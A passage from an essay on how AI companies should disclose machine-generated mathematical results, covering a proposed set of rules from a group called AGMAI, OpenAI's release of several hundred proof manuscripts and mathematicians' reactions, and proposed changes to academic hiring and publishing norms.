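The rule must also require companies to name the problem. When OpenAI announced more than 100 solutions on 21 September without giving details, mathematicians in many fields spent 15 days wondering whether their own problem was among those solved.

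#### Reporting failures

AGMAI asks companies to explain how they came to use AI on each problem. For the bound of 186, such an explanation could have settled whether news of Stadlmann's work influenced OpenAI. For releases with many results, AGMAI also asks how the companies chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve.

The rule would have come too late to help Stadlmann in August. But if OpenAI had listed its unsolved problems when it released ten proofs on 1 August, and prime gaps had been on the list, she would have learned of its interest from the company itself, three weeks before the rumour.

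The company already has the records, so the report would take little work. It might still be reluctant, since customers would learn from a list of failures what the model can't do, and competitors would learn what to try. Outsiders would also struggle to detect a false report. They can't count attempts that left no public trace, and a company could make its success rate look better by choosing which problems count as comparable.

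#### Crediting sources

AGMAI wants a company to cite earlier work even when its model found the same idea independently. This rule would have changed little in OpenAI's paper on the bound of 186, which already cites its main sources.

This requires a thorough literature search. Models can do much of it, but AGMAI doubts that they can yet attribute ideas as well as mathematicians are expected to, so an expert may still have to check the result. Breaches are fairly easy to notice because people tend to recognise their own arguments, as two mathematicians reportedly did after the August release.

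#### Writing readably

Taking time to write well can conflict with disclosing promptly. On 15 August Buckmaster and Alpöge proved a result for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, similar to the later Navier–Stokes solution. They had checked the proof in Lean, but the models' English explanation was barely readable, so they began rewriting it step by step, as AGMAI would later recommend. By Buckmaster's account, rumours of their work reached OpenAI before they could publish, and the delay lost them their lead.

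A stricter standard of writing might have further delayed OpenAI's paper on prime gaps. A company could reconcile the two rules by releasing the theorem and the checked proof first and promising a readable version by a fixed date. De Toffoli and Duede argue that a formally certified answer is not yet a real solution, because mathematicians also need a proof they can understand and use. On that view, a company would earn full credit only when it released the readable version.

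AGMAI asks for friendly introductions, precise statements and standard terminology. Anyone can recognize a badly written paper, but people will disagree about how good the writing must be. At a journal, an editor and referees would decide, whereas a company that publishes on its own website decides for itself.

#### Consulting people who work on the problem

Consultation would have helped Stadlmann most. The idea follows from Tao's complaint that companies don't work with experts in the field, though neither AGMAI's technical rules for releasing results nor the Leiden recommendations include it. OpenAI cited her paper as forthcoming, so it knew whom to consult. They could have agreed to publish on the same day, or OpenAI could have given her a few weeks to finish her stronger results. According to the press accounts, OpenAI's plans were news to her, which suggests that they had no such agreement.

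The company would need only a few messages and perhaps a short delay. The mathematician would take a bigger risk, because a company with a strong model might finish her work once it knows what she has. A group like AGMAI could reduce this risk by receiving both results and setting a common date, without showing either side the other's proof.

OpenAI's list of references would have been good evidence of a breach, but in other cases it would be hard to prove that a company knew about a rival. A company that tries thousands of problems can't find everyone working on them, so the duty would have to cover only people it has heard of.

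### The release of 6 October

On 6 October, a week after AGMAI published its recommendations, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three within 24 hours because of errors. This is why some critics refer to 719 manuscripts.

OpenAI said it had drawn on AGMAI's advice. The table compares the main requests with what the company did, using its announcement and the count by Leech and colleagues.

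| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models closed to outsiders | Declined, saying that it was important to continue |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository and said it was exploring alternatives |
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for every result | Did this for ten results |
| Give the time and estimated cost | Estimated the computing used, on average about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
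| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Supplied complete Lean certificates for 42% of the results |
| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Gave the number of problems attempted |
| Cite related ideas and follow the conventions of a mathematical paper | Promised to improve citations and writing in future releases |
| Pay for human understanding through independent institutions | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

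This was more than OpenAI had disclosed about the bound of 186, for which it published neither the number of attempts nor the cost. One week was also too short to rewrite several hundred papers, though OpenAI chose the date. Lack of time is a poor excuse for not publishing the other 362 sets of prompts, which would have taken very little work. The company may have wanted to keep its methods secret.

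#### Errors, credit and writing

Huiberts wrote that the papers contained errors serious enough for retraction, that OpenAI had left out code it had promised, and that the proofs were "fiendishly hard to parse". She called the papers "exhaust fumes" from the company's internal benchmarking and thought any journal would easily reject them.

By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn or repaired only about 2% of the papers. The true error rate was probably higher, since few people could have read many of the papers in four days.

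Some of the papers also depend on others, so an error in one can spread. One paper is about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can tell if any given equation has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the same release. Publishing such results separately is normal if other papers need them, which weakens Huiberts's complaint that OpenAI cut its work into too many pieces. But checking this theorem still requires reading three papers.

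Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) reports that the mathematician Roman Sauer found a favourite technique of his, and two papers that had used it, in what he called "deeply creative" solutions to two very different problems. This suggests that OpenAI's model identified its sources in at least those cases, but Calegari thought that OpenAI's papers violated mathematicians' expectations about attribution.

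Huiberts adds that ChatGPT users had already found some of the results and were writing them up. The consultation rule would have protected them only if OpenAI had known about their work, and reading their private chats to find out would have been a worse offence.

Huiberts also argues that experts would soon have found similar results, and that the release was normal progress for the technology. Other mathematicians were far more impressed. Tim Santens, writing for Proofs and Prompts, had considered the quasi-Riemann hypothesis "complete science fiction". Alex Kontorovich, quoted in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026), said, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal". But Huiberts was right about the pace, since Alpöge and Claude proved the full Riemann hypothesis the following month.

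OpenAI has mainly answered its critics by promising to do better. It set up procedures for revising and citing the papers, and the early withdrawals and repairs show that it acted on at least some corrections. It also plans to release the model, which would let mathematicians use the system that had been competing with them. The company had become more open about its methods, but it apparently took less care writing the proofs in the October papers than in the one on 186.

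### Changing mathematics instead of the companies

Calegari thinks mathematicians would do better to work on their own rules, because they have much more control over hiring, publishing and training than over "trillion-dollar companies". Jerome Buzzi made a similar objection in a comment on Hairer's post. He wrote that if the companies had been interested in academic standards, they could easily have hired mathematicians to help meet them.

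The October release partly supports this view, since OpenAI refused the request that would have restricted it most. But public pressure had some effect. OpenAI announced its work with an advisory group ten days after the declaration and later published kinds of figures it had previously kept private.

Rules for companies also don't cover people like Sharifi and Kintali, who used AI models to obtain their own bounds. Such users are more likely to care about the profession's standards, especially if they want academic jobs or journal publications.

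Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) suggests changes to those standards. Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry attended the summit on 22 and 23 October. They want departments to start now on the changes to review and hiring that are within their own control. They also want universities to adjust incentives as the relative value of different kinds of scholarly work changes, and to give credit for taking part in large collaborations. They think publications should make more room for exposition and databases. They expect some of these changes to create more work for academic staff at first.

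Such changes could have helped Stadlmann without any cooperation from OpenAI. If employers had valued her method as much as the record, she would have lost less when a company got a smaller number, and she would have had less reason to publish early. But one department can't achieve this alone, because young mathematicians apply to many universities and will still race for records if most of them reward records.

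Universities also can't easily pay for the work that a large release creates. Leech and colleagues estimate that the computing for an average October result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. If an expert needed just one month to understand each of the 372 results and explain it to others, the total would be 31 years of work. Better hiring rules would give people credit for this work, but somebody would still have to pay their salaries. OpenAI promised to fund workshops and conferences but did not say how much it would spend.
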